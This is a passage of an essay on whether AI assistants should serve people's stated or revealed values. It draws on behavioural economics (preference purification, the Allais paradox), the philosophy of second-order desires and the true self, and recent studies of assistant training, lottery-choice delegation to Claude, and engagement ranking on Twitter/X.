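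Beliefs cause a similar problem. Behaviour only partly reveals how a person or machine thinks the world works, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers people who give an AI feedback after seeing only part of what it did. Their beliefs about the part they didn't see affect what their feedback reveals about their goals.

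Most of these methods assume that there is a reward function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes assistance games for this assumption. In that framework, an AI treats a person's utility function as unknown and lets her correct it. The AI can be very unsure what her utility function is while still assuming that she has one. Economists have been arguing for some time about whether people have utility functions at all.

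### Which price is the mistake?

Psychologists have found that people's choices can depend on details that seem irrelevant, which makes it hard for welfare economists to judge policies by people's preferences. Many behavioural economists respond by treating the effect of such details as a mistake and trying to work out what people would have chosen without it. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, for example, want to help people make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Following Hausman, critics call this approach *preference purification*.

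Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts how the person acts on them. They think psychology doesn't support this picture.

One of their examples is a 1990 experiment on coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. They gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same amounts. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those who were choosing and $7.12 for those who were selling.

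Psychologists can explain this gap. Sellers think about losing a mug, choosers think about gaining one, and losses feel larger than gains. But the explanation doesn't show which price is wrong. If an AI is shopping for a student who would have given both answers, and it finds the mug for $5, it should buy the mug if it is really worth $7.12 to her but not if it is really worth $3.12. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, she might value the mug at $3.12 and have a planner that exaggerates losses, or value it at $7.12 and have a planner that underrates gains. She might also value it at $5 and have a planner that does some of both.

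The economist Maurice Allais devised a more puzzling case. A version discussed by the statistician Leonard Savage uses a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which will be drawn. People first choose between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
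| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people choose Gambles 1 and 4, but an expected utility maximiser couldn't strictly prefer both to their alternatives. If winning nothing has a score of 0, $500,000 a score of 1 and $2,500,000 a score of $x$, then preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that $1 > 0.1x + 0.89$, so $x$ must be below 1.1. But preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that $0.1x > 0.11$, so $x$ must be above 1.1.

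Savage himself chose Gambles 1 and 4 when he first saw the problem, in a form without tickets. He then laid it out as in the table and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice. Without those tickets, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and said he had corrected an error.

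Infante and colleagues reply that Savage only added a third choice and used it to settle the other two. Someone else could keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, which would be just as consistent. Expected utility theory rules out choosing both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, but it doesn't identify which choice is the mistake. There may be no mistake, since some theories of rational choice allow that combination. When psychologists gave people arguments about the problem in 1974, some changed their minds about which answer was rational.

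Three health economists have proposed a way to correct such choices. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. People tend to treat the step from a 99 per cent chance to certainty as larger than the step from 10 to 11 per cent, which would explain the Allais choices. Their method estimates this distortion and removes it.

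Infante and colleagues doubt that the patient has made an error. Someone who has just read that a probability is 1 per cent will say "1 per cent" if asked, so he has no false belief to correct. He may simply care about certainty. Infante and colleagues would accept the method if its defenders claimed less for it. A doctor has to decide somehow, and she can adjust the patient's answers to fit her own way of making decisions, much as a statistician might record one address for a man with two homes. They call this *regularisation*. An AI assistant could do the same, as long as its makers didn't claim that it had discovered what the patient really wanted.

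### When there is nothing to recover

Infante and colleagues also argue that there may be no hidden preference to find. They imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.

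Even with this, Joe may be unable to tell whether the cake or the fruit is better overall. If so, he can take whichever catches his eye without making an error in reasoning. The cafeteria's manager then can't arrange the counter to suit Joe's true preference, because Joe doesn't have one.

This is a more radical objection than Armstrong and Mindermann's, whose theorem allows for the possibility that Joe has a true reward function that observers can't identify from his behaviour. Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it is safe to say that she would rather pay less. But that is because prices rank the two options objectively, and nothing similar ranks cake against fruit.

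Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replies that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. He imagines Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Knowing what matters most to Joe is enough to say that he would prefer fruit if he were thinking clearly.

*'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, adds details to Joe's story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have been just as sorry to find that he had brought only enough money for fruit. Hausman's argument assumes that Joe thinks clearly at the mirror and not in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which of the two is his true self may not help, because his answer could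 also depend on where he is.

The rejoinder is convincing if Joe is truly torn, but less so if he regrets the cake nearly every time, in many different settings, and never regrets the fruit. In that case, his judgements agree well enough to support Hausman's conclusion, whether or not a rational agent inside him produced them.

A later defence of purification also tries to avoid relying on the inner agent. It uses the philosopher John Broome's account of *structural rationality*, which concerns only whether a person's attitudes fit together. A person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her current ones. This definition doesn't require a special process in her brain to produce them.

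Suppose a woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, knows that the choice is hers and intends to have cake. She can become consistent by changing only one intention, either by deciding to have the fruit or by giving up on being healthy. The defence suggests breaking such ties with widely accepted views about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. This is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need.

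Counting how many other attitudes depend on each intention sometimes breaks the tie instead. If she also runs every morning, has given up smoking and worries about her blood pressure, giving up on health would leave much more of her life making no sense. The mug case is harder because few other attitudes depend on either price, so lowering the seller's and raising the chooser's look like equally small changes.

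### If the optimiser is real

Taylor can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and keep her definition of values. The theorem treats all pairs that produce the same behaviour as equally good, but if Mina's brain really contains a maximiser, some of those pairs describe it wrongly, even if they predict what she does. The theorem mainly undermines inverse planning as an independent way to find out what the maximiser aims at. An AI that watches Mina needs to know how her maximiser goes wrong before it can tell what the maximiser is aiming for. It would have to learn this from what people say about themselves and one another, or from neuroscience, which still relies on people's choices and reports.

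The complaint that nobody has found an inner rational agent is a weaker objection to her view. Her maximiser is supposed to be a physical process, so researchers could find evidence for it, and it only needs to be approximately rational. But the argument about Joe would still hold if they found it. Suppose neuroscientists found the circuit that prices mugs, and it produced $7.12 for owners and $3.12 for choosers. An AI could not read a single price from it. If the brain assembles values during each decision, as Sripada thinks, many small preferences are probably like this. An AI would have a better chance of identifying long-standing aims. In the version where Mina is lying to her parents, she wants to paint at home, at school and on holiday, and changes her story only when her family might hear.

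Taylor's picture also resembles the one that Infante and colleagues criticise, except that the shell is social pressure instead of bias. The picture is accurate for the Mina who is lying, and she could confirm it, because she knows that medicine is a cover story. The Mina who believes in medicine would reverse it, placing her ambition on the inside and treating her tired evenings as interference. Even if a neuroscientist found a maximiser in her brain and proved that it aims at painting, she could accept the finding and still say that the evenings are her mistake.

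## Why might stated or endorsed values count instead?

The Mina who believes in medicine calls her evenings at the easel a mistake. She is only being stubborn unless her belief has a claim to count that a maximiser in her brain lacks. Millidge thinks people build their values in language, so those values largely consist of concepts like the ones she uses to explain her belief. Several philosophers offer another reason to side with her, which is that a person can have a strong motive without it reflecting where that person stands.

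### Values learned from language

Millidge's comment on Taylor's essay summarised a view he had set out at length in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). He calls the theory speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. He starts by observing that people, unlike expected utility maximisers, often don't know what they want out of life, and that a book or a conversation can change what they value. He thinks this is because no part of the brain stores a fixed utility function.

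In his account, a child learns language much as a language model does, by predicting what she will hear. Adults talk constantly about who is fair, brave or selfish, so she needs those concepts to make sense of what they say. The concepts don't motivate her at first, but they start to because adults use "fair" alongside words she already has good feelings about, such as "good" and "right", and praise her for sharing. Her brain comes to treat the thought of acting fairly as rewarding, and she can then plan by asking herself what a fair person would do.

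On this account, innate rewards matter less once people are fed and safe. A very hungry man plans mostly around food. Someone with a full stomach and a free evening gets little guidance from hunger or cold, so she asks what she *should* do and draws most of the answer from her culture. If this is right, Mina's talk of medicine can express a motive in its own right rather than cover for her real ones, and an AI that looked only at her innate drives would miss it.

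One reader objected that the drive for status doesn't switch off when people have eaten. Millidge agreed that status is rewarding in itself, but pointed out that people win it by living up to whatever those around them admire, so the same drive produces very different conduct in different places. Another reader said people can value things they struggle to put into words. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts that language shapes, more than the words themselves. This reply is sensible, but it means a person could hold such a value without ever stating it.

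Millidge thinks moral philosophers will never find a consistent system behind these concepts, just as linguists will never find a grammar that explains every quirk of a language. But an AI can learn a language from text without such a grammar, and he thinks it can learn values from the same text. It also doesn't need human appetites. People who praise honesty still lie when it benefits them, but developers don't have to build that temptation into an AI. He hopes AI systems can be "as we say, not as we do".

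He divides the work into three problems. First, an AI has to form the right concepts, which he expects to happen mostly by default as models improve. Second, training has to make the AI pursue those concepts. Third, the AI has to keep pursuing them despite people who try to trick or persuade it, and despite its own planning, which may find actions that score well on its idea of fairness without being fair.

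He is least sure how to make an AI pursue the right concepts. His evidence from early 2023 was that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump. He doubted that its trainers had rated any such songs, so it had probably extended a general political leaning to a new case. This suggests that training can instil a broad attitude from limited examples, but also that the attitude may be one the trainers did not intend.

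### Knowing what people say

Taylor accepts that an AI could learn to predict what people would say about their values in all sorts of situations, but she denies that this would make it serve what they want. It could fail to do so in two ways.

An AI might know Mina's values without caring about them. A system that understood her perfectly could use that understanding to sell her things. Taylor makes this point about the related problem of getting an AI to feed Alice rather than itself, saying that knowledge somewhere inside the AI doesn't give it the right goal. Millidge also lists this as an unsolved problem, so the two disagree about it less than their exchange suggests.

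An AI might care about the wrong thing because what people say differs from what they want. An AI trained to predict people's judgements well would have to learn their values. But it would also have to learn what they say under pressure, and its predictions would not distinguish between the two.

Millidge himself describes a further weakness, which is that people start to like an idea if they often hear it alongside things they already like. He thinks most propaganda works this way, and that the effect explains why people who share one political opinion tend to share others with no logical connection to it. He also thinks any mind that keeps learning from what it hears will have this weakness. A value can therefore consist of concepts and truly motivate someone even if the person holds it because a party or company paid for the repetition. His theory explains how the values people talk about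 come to motivate them, but it gives no reason why those values should take priority when they conflict with something else the person wants.

### Wanting to want something else

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined an addict who hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to stay off it, but the craving is stronger, and he takes it. He also has a *second-order desire*, a desire about his own desires. He wants the desire to stay clean to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt thinks that the addict thereby makes that desire more truly his own and distances himself from the craving. When he takes the drug, he can reasonably say that the craving moved him against his will.

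Only some second-order desires have this effect. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving to understand his patients, without wanting to take the drug. The unwilling addict wants a particular desire to govern what he does, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. Frankfurt also imagines an addict who has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. An AI that gave this man whatever he craved most might harm him, but it wouldn't be overriding any preference of his about which desire to act on.

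Daniel used to take cocaine and now wants to stay off it for his daughter's sake. Suppose that at the next party his craving is stronger than his resolve. If an AI measured both and fetched him the drug because the craving was stronger, it would be taking sides against him.

Taylor could answer that other people's pressure also shapes what a person wants to want. A gay man who grew up in a strict church may wish he could stop being attracted to men. He fits Frankfurt's description just as well as the addict does, but many people would say that the attraction is part of who he is and that the wish came from the church.

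### Valuing and desiring

Gary Watson raised a different objection in 1975, that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If having a craving isn't enough to make it represent what the addict really wants, it is unclear why having a desire about the craving would be. Adding a third-order desire would only repeat the problem.

Watson proposed that desiring and valuing differ in kind. To *desire* something is to feel drawn to it, while to *value* it is to judge it worth having or doing. One of his examples is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket. He sees nothing good in doing so, even while he feels the urge. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) gives the example of a mother who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes wants to scream at him. We can say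 that she wants both, but it would be wrong to say that she values screaming at him.

For Watson, a person's values are the aims she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life. On this view her words matter, but not all of them express her values. The Mina who wants to go to art school isn't expressing a value when she says "medicine" to keep the peace at dinner. The Mina who has misjudged herself is a harder case, because she is calm and sincere but has never seen what she is judging.

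Watson later saw a problem with tying values so closely to judgement. People sometimes do things they don't think best, yet embrace them completely because they are fun or thrilling. Mina might judge that she ought to study, but paint until midnight instead and be glad she did. Her judgement in favour of studying wouldn't show that she regards the painting as an intrusion.

### Weakness of will

Watson's distinction works best when the person regrets what she did. Philosophers traditionally call someone weak-willed if she acts against her own judgement about what to do. If a person's values were whatever moved her most, she could never fail to live up to them. When the Mina who believes in medicine spent her evenings painting, that would only show that she preferred painting.

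Millidge's theory offers some explanations for such failures. Basic rewards can train a person to do things without involving her concepts of how she ought to live, which we usually call temptation. Habits of thought can also outlast the values that once supported them. Mina may have started painting every night when she still hoped to be an artist and kept it up after changing her mind.

Her stated value has the better claim here partly because she considered more when she formed it. When she plans her week on Sunday, she considers the exam, her love of painting and how tired she will be, and asks the assistant to put the paints away until Saturday. At eight on Tuesday evening she considers little except how tired she is. She is annoyed with herself on Wednesday morning, but has never regretted an evening of study. If she regretted studying just as often, or made her plans only when her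 mother was in the room, her stated value would have a much weaker claim.

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks weakness of will is giving up a resolution too easily. Suppose that on Tuesday Mina tells herself one more evening won't matter. By then she may judge that painting is fine, so she isn't acting against her judgement. But she made her resolution in order to resist that thought. If an assistant asks for her values at eight o'clock, her answer will be sincere, and the assistant may still be wrong to act on it.

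The qualification "too easily" matters because some resolutions deserve to fail. If a man swears never to speak to his brother again and then calls him, he has broken his word to himself, but most of us would be glad.

### Huckleberry Finn

Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has a much more serious example. Huck, a white boy in the American South before the Civil War, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes what everyone has taught him, that Jim is someone's property and that helping him is stealing. When Jim starts talking about freeing his wife and children too, Huck's conscience troubles him so much that he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to give Jim away, so he says "white" and lets them think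 there is smallpox on board.

Afterwards, Huck still believes in his principles and thinks he was too weak to do the right thing. His judgement and resolution both favoured turning Jim in, and he wanted the courage to act on them. An AI that served Huck's endorsed values would have helped him find the slave hunters.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can't argue for protecting Jim, because every reason he knows how to state favors turning Jim in. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who told SS generals that mass murder was hard on their feelings and praised them for carrying it out anyway. Bennett thinks people should test their principles against their sympathies and be ready to change the principles. He doesn't think they should always follow their feelings, since sympathy can fail too, and principles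 can keep someone decent when it does.

Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. In her reading, his time with Jim has made him aware that Jim is a person like himself, though he never puts it in those words. This awareness stops him from turning Jim in, and Jim's humanity is also what would make turning him in wrong. Huck therefore does the right thing for the right reason while believing that it is wrong. Arpaly's argument supports a hidden motive over a stated value only when the motive responds to what makes an act right. It doesn't support Daniel's craving, which responds mainly to what cocaine once did to his brain.

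Huck's case shows that people can act better than the values they endorse. It is less clear what it shows about whose values an AI should serve, because the main reason not to help Huck find the slave hunters is what would happen to Jim, and that reason would be just as good if Huck had no sympathy for him. A fairer test would be a choice that affects nobody else. Suppose a woman believes, as her parents did, that resting is sinful, but she often slips out to sit in the garden for an hour and scolds herself afterwards. Many people would think her resting is wiser than her principles. The intuition is weaker than in Huck's case, but it suggests that the values a person endorses don't always determine what is good for them.

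### Where people look for the true self

Most people side with the addict's judgement against his craving, but with Huck's feelings against his judgement. In both cases they side with the motive they approve of. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether people do this more generally.

Newman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Knobe and Roedder. Some participants read about a man who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. Others read about a man, loosely based on Huck, who believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. Both men wish the pull would go away, so by Watson's definition neither values what it draws him to do. But participants tended to say the second man valued equality, while the first did not value discrimination. May and Holton found a similar pattern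 for weakness of will. People were less inclined to call someone weak-willed for giving in to a desire if they thought the desire was good.

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked directly about the "true self". In their first study, 130 people read about characters who had changed for the better, for the worse or in some neutral way, such as in the type of computer they liked. For each change, participants said whether it came from the character's true self (the deepest part of him), his surface self (things he had learned from society or others) or neither. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans, who each judged four changes of each kind.

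| Kind of change | Average number attributed to the true self, out of 4 | How true to himself or herself the person now was, on a nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| For the better | 2.72 | 6.8 |
| For the worse | 2.14 | 5.2 |
| Neutral | 1.46 | 5.7 |

One of the largest differences was in a story about alcoholism, where about 65 per cent of participants attributed a change for the better to the true self but only 35 per cent did so for a change for the worse. The result was clearly reversed in one story, about a boss, where 59 per cent attributed a change for the worse to the true self and 44 per cent did so for a change for the better.

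In the second study, some characters moved towards values that conservatives tend to favour, for example by becoming religious, and others towards values that liberals tend to favour, for example by giving up sexist views. Participants rated how far each change was the person's true self emerging. In Lee and Feldman's sample, liberals gave the liberal changes 6.1 out of 9 on average and the conservative changes 4.9. Conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.6 and the conservative changes 6.6. The pattern was the same but much weaker in the original study, which had 201 participants.

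The third study is the most relevant to stated and hidden values, because it set a reflective belief against a feeling. Some participants read about a man who felt disgust at gay people but believed, on reflection, that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but believed, on reflection, that this was wrong. Participants then judged whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to count only the accepting belief, while conservatives tended to count only the disapproving one, so neither group consistently identified the true self with reflection or with feeling. Lee and Feldman did not repeat this study, so there is less evidence for its result.

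The general tendency to think well of the true self seems widespread. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman, in *The True Self*, report it among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among misanthropes. When they wrote, the only way researchers had found to remove it was to tell participants outright that someone's true self was bad.

### What this does to the examples

These results weaken arguments on both sides that rely on vivid cases. The example of Frankfurt's addict may persuade readers partly because they think people should stay off drugs, and the example of Huck partly because they think Jim should be free. Someone who thinks the addict's judgement reflects his real self, but that the gay churchgoer's desire reflects his, needs a reason for treating the two cases differently, and saying "that is who he really is" only repeats the conclusion.

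Taylor's view faces the same difficulty. Taylor's definition counts a sadist's hidden wants as his real ones, just as it does a frightened person's. This is easy to believe of a frightened person who secretly wants freedom, art or love, but few people find it easy to believe of a sadist.

Moral approval may not fully explain people's judgements about the true self. Participants attributed slightly more than half of the changes for the worse to the true self, so approval changed some of their answers without deciding all of them. They also knew almost nothing about the characters, so they may have guessed from what they knew of people in general. It is reasonable to guess that a man who drinks too much would rather stop. Such guesses explain the political results less well, because liberals and conservatives read the same stories. Still, each group may think most people are like them deep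 down.

The experiments also matter for training AI. Suppose a company trains an AI to identify users' true selves and checks its answers against the judgements of human raters. If most of the raters are liberal, the AI may learn to treat a user's religious conversion as superficial. If they admire doctors, it may conclude that Mina's true self is a doctor. It is safer to rely on arguments that don't depend on anyone's sense of who she really is, such as the fact that when she is rested and unobserved, she plans to study, and that she regrets it when she doesn't.

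### Being able to answer back

Another argument for stated values concerns how other people, or an AI, should treat the person who states them. If Mina says she values medicine, the assistant can ask her why and point out that she has never spent a day on a ward, and she can defend her view or change it. If she complains about the timetable a week later, the assistant can remind her that she requested it, and she can reply that she was wrong.

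She has no such authority over an inference. If the assistant tells her that her evenings show she wants to paint, anything she says in reply is more data for it to interpret. It might even treat a firm denial as a sign that somebody is pressuring her. She could challenge its methods if she understood them, but she couldn't change its conclusion by giving a good reason to be a doctor.

The philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes two ways of asking what you want, which helps explain why this matters. Mina can look at her record, as an observer would, and predict that she will paint tonight. She can also try to make up her mind by thinking about medicine and painting rather than her record, and then her answer partly settles what she wants. An AI that acts on her record makes the decision while she is still considering it.

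Isaiah Berlin gave a political version of this warning in a 1958 lecture. Rulers who claim to know what their subjects' "real" selves want can ignore what those subjects ask for and tell themselves they are setting people free. Berlin was thinking mainly of rulers who appealed to a higher, rational self, so his warning also applies to endorsed values if someone else decides what a person would endorse. The true-self experiments add to the worry, because rulers and AI developers will tend to see whatever they already approve of as part of other people's true selves.

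### When the answer isn't free

The argument from agency assumes that a person can safely change her answer, but Mina can't when she is lying to her parents. Each time she says "medicine", she gives them another promise to hold her to. Interrogators in police states hold prisoners to confessions in the same way. In these cases, treating a statement as authoritative gives authority to whoever extracted it, so Taylor is right to look beyond the statement for what the person wants.

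An inference about what someone wants can also be a reason to ask them again, rather than to act for them. Suppose a nurse is treating a woman for a broken wrist. The woman says she fell, while her husband stands beside her and answers most of the questions. The nurse suspects that he did it and that his wife wants to leave him. She could act on her guess and arrange a place in a refuge, but a careful nurse would find an excuse to send him out of the room and ask again. The woman could then answer more freely, and she would still decide what to do.

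An assistant could treat Mina's evenings the same way. They are a good reason to ask her about painting privately, so that her parents can't read her reply, and to mention when art school applications close, but not to cancel the timetable without telling her.

This won't help everyone. Sometimes there is no safe place to ask, and some people will give the same answer in private because they have hidden the threat from themselves, as Taylor points out, or have grown up believing what their parents only pretended to believe. An AI then has to accept the answer or overrule it, and either choice will sometimes be wrong. If it wrongly accepts what Mina says, she can correct it as soon as she is ready to say something else, but if it overrules her and treats her objections as symptoms, it may never find out that it was wrong.

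That is a reason to accept the answer in ordinary cases, but a weaker one when the person is about to do something irreversible. A man who signs his house over to the leader of the sect he lives with may not be able to get it back. A friend who suspected pressure could refuse to help with the paperwork that week and first persuade him to spend a few days away from the sect.

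## What happens when AI systems follow people's choices or their words?

Companies that train AI assistants have to decide how far to take millions of users at their word. In practice, they train on a mixture of what people say and what people do.

### The signals behind today's assistants

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a model that predicts text. Its developer then has it write answers to many requests, scores the answers, and adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write high-scoring ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores for ChatGPT depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it. Four human signals matter most here:

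| Signal | Who gives it | What they do | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Paid raters | Pick the better of two answers | A statement, though it looks like a choice |
| Written principles | The developer | Describe how the assistant should behave | A statement |
| User ratings | Users | Click thumbs up or thumbs down | A statement |
| Usage | Users | Keep using the assistant or stop | A choice |

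Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two recent versions of Claude confirms that the company still pays crowd workers for "preference selection". Developers usually train a second model to predict which answers raters would pick, then use its predictions as scores. But raters don't have to live with the results of their choices. A rater who picks the answer that tells a stranger to resign, for example, doesn't risk her own salary. Her choice is therefore more like an answer to a survey question than a decision about her own life.

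Written principles are statements of the company's values. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic replaced a simple list of principles with a longer "constitution" in January 2026. Anthropic calls this document the final authority on its vision for Claude. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revises partly in response to what it learns about users' preferences. Mina's instructions to an assistant are also statements, but the assistant reads them after its developer has trained it on everyone else's signals.

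OpenAI mostly considers usage at the end of development. Before releasing a new model, it gives the model to a small number of users and looks at how they use it, how they rate it and which answers they prefer in side-by-side comparisons.

Comparisons between AI answers leave out much of what people would say if asked. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to cite sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and on request. A rater who clicks on the left-hand answer can't convey any of this, or how strongly she prefers that answer.

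Researchers often don't say what people's statements and choices are supposed to indicate. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. It also describes a shift from human raters to AI models that judge other models' answers. Those judgements are not statements or choices made by people.

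### Thirteen pairs of lotteries

The most direct comparison of words and choices is *Should I State or Should I Show?*, an experiment by the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang. They asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. One pair offered a sure payment or an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, with their earlier choices still on the screen. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to test the AI. Real money depended on both the AI's choices and their own.

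Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a person's first 13 choices and gave another copy the instructions that person had written. Both had to predict the person's later choices. Excluding people who wrote useless instructions or pasted in text left 267 subjects.

| What the AI knew about the person | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
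| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

If the pairs were harder, two choices were enough to equal the written instructions.

The lead of three percentage points is statistically solid but small, less than half a question out of 13. It looks more impressive next to the AI's score when it guessed what people in general would do. That score was 65 per cent, and the choices added nine points to it while the instructions added six.

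People seem to have had trouble putting what they wanted into words. The instructions that Claude wrote from their choices worked nearly as well as the choices themselves, so text could carry most of the information. Claude's instructions were about six times as long as the ones people wrote. But when the researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

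The results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent, instructions for 28 per cent, and the two tied for the rest. People who made more Allais-type choices were harder to predict by either method, but especially from their instructions. People couldn't tell which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56 per cent picked the better one, excluding ties, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

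The experiment can't show that choices reveal people's values, because it scores the AI against their later choices. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that copies the mistake is marked correct. For example, the Mina who believes in medicine still paints on 95 evenings out of 100. An agent that had seen her past evenings could predict "painting" every time and be right 95 per cent of the time. An agent that went by her request for a study timetable would be right only 5 per cent of the time, even though it would be doing what she asked.

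Nobody in the experiment was under social pressure, such as pressure to prefer the sure payment, so the results don't show how the two methods would compare if people had a reason to hide what they wanted. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases where social desirability or a weakness for immediate rewards makes people's words differ from their choices, and they acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

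### What people click on

Social media companies have relied on people's choices for much longer than AI companies have. Their ranking systems mostly predict what each user will engage with, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). One set held the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

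The table shows the effect of ranking tweets by engagement, compared with showing the newest tweets. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Measure | Effect of ranking by engagement |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
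| Reader's opinion of the other political side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but wanted the ranked political tweets less. Twitter had found in its own experiments that ranking makes people spend more time on the site. Someone who judged only by time spent would have concluded that users were happier with all the ranked tweets.

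Milli and colleagues tested ranking tweets by what people say they want. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly 20 that person had seen. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan. However, hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers got a better result by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. That rule reflects a view about how people should treat their opponents, which came from neither the users' clicks nor their answers.

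The users' answers have weaknesses too. They gave up nothing by answering, and some may have been too embarrassed to admit wanting angry tweets. Still, there is some evidence that such answers predict what people do later. In the 2025 version of their article, Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay.

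A later study of X suggests that some kinds of engagement fit people's stated values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and checked which values appeared in the posts that X's ranking system favoured. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings of the values matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

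| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts the user follows | 0.30 |
| Posts that the ranking system favoured | −0.15 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 for Democrats, 0.22 for Republicans |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans |

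People often reply to posts to argue with them. Code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argued with a post could see more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the negative correlation but say it still needs a proper test. Their figures for replies are also rough, since fewer than 7 per cent of the engagements they recorded were replies.

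Following an account and replying to a post are both choices, but people's follows match their stated values far better than their replies do. One likely reason is that people follow accounts to arrange what they will see later, whereas they reply on impulse. The high figures for reposts need more caution because reposts are public, and people may repost whatever suits the values they want to be known for. Their reposts and stated values would then agree even if both were partly for show.

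### Two reasons to watch nine videos

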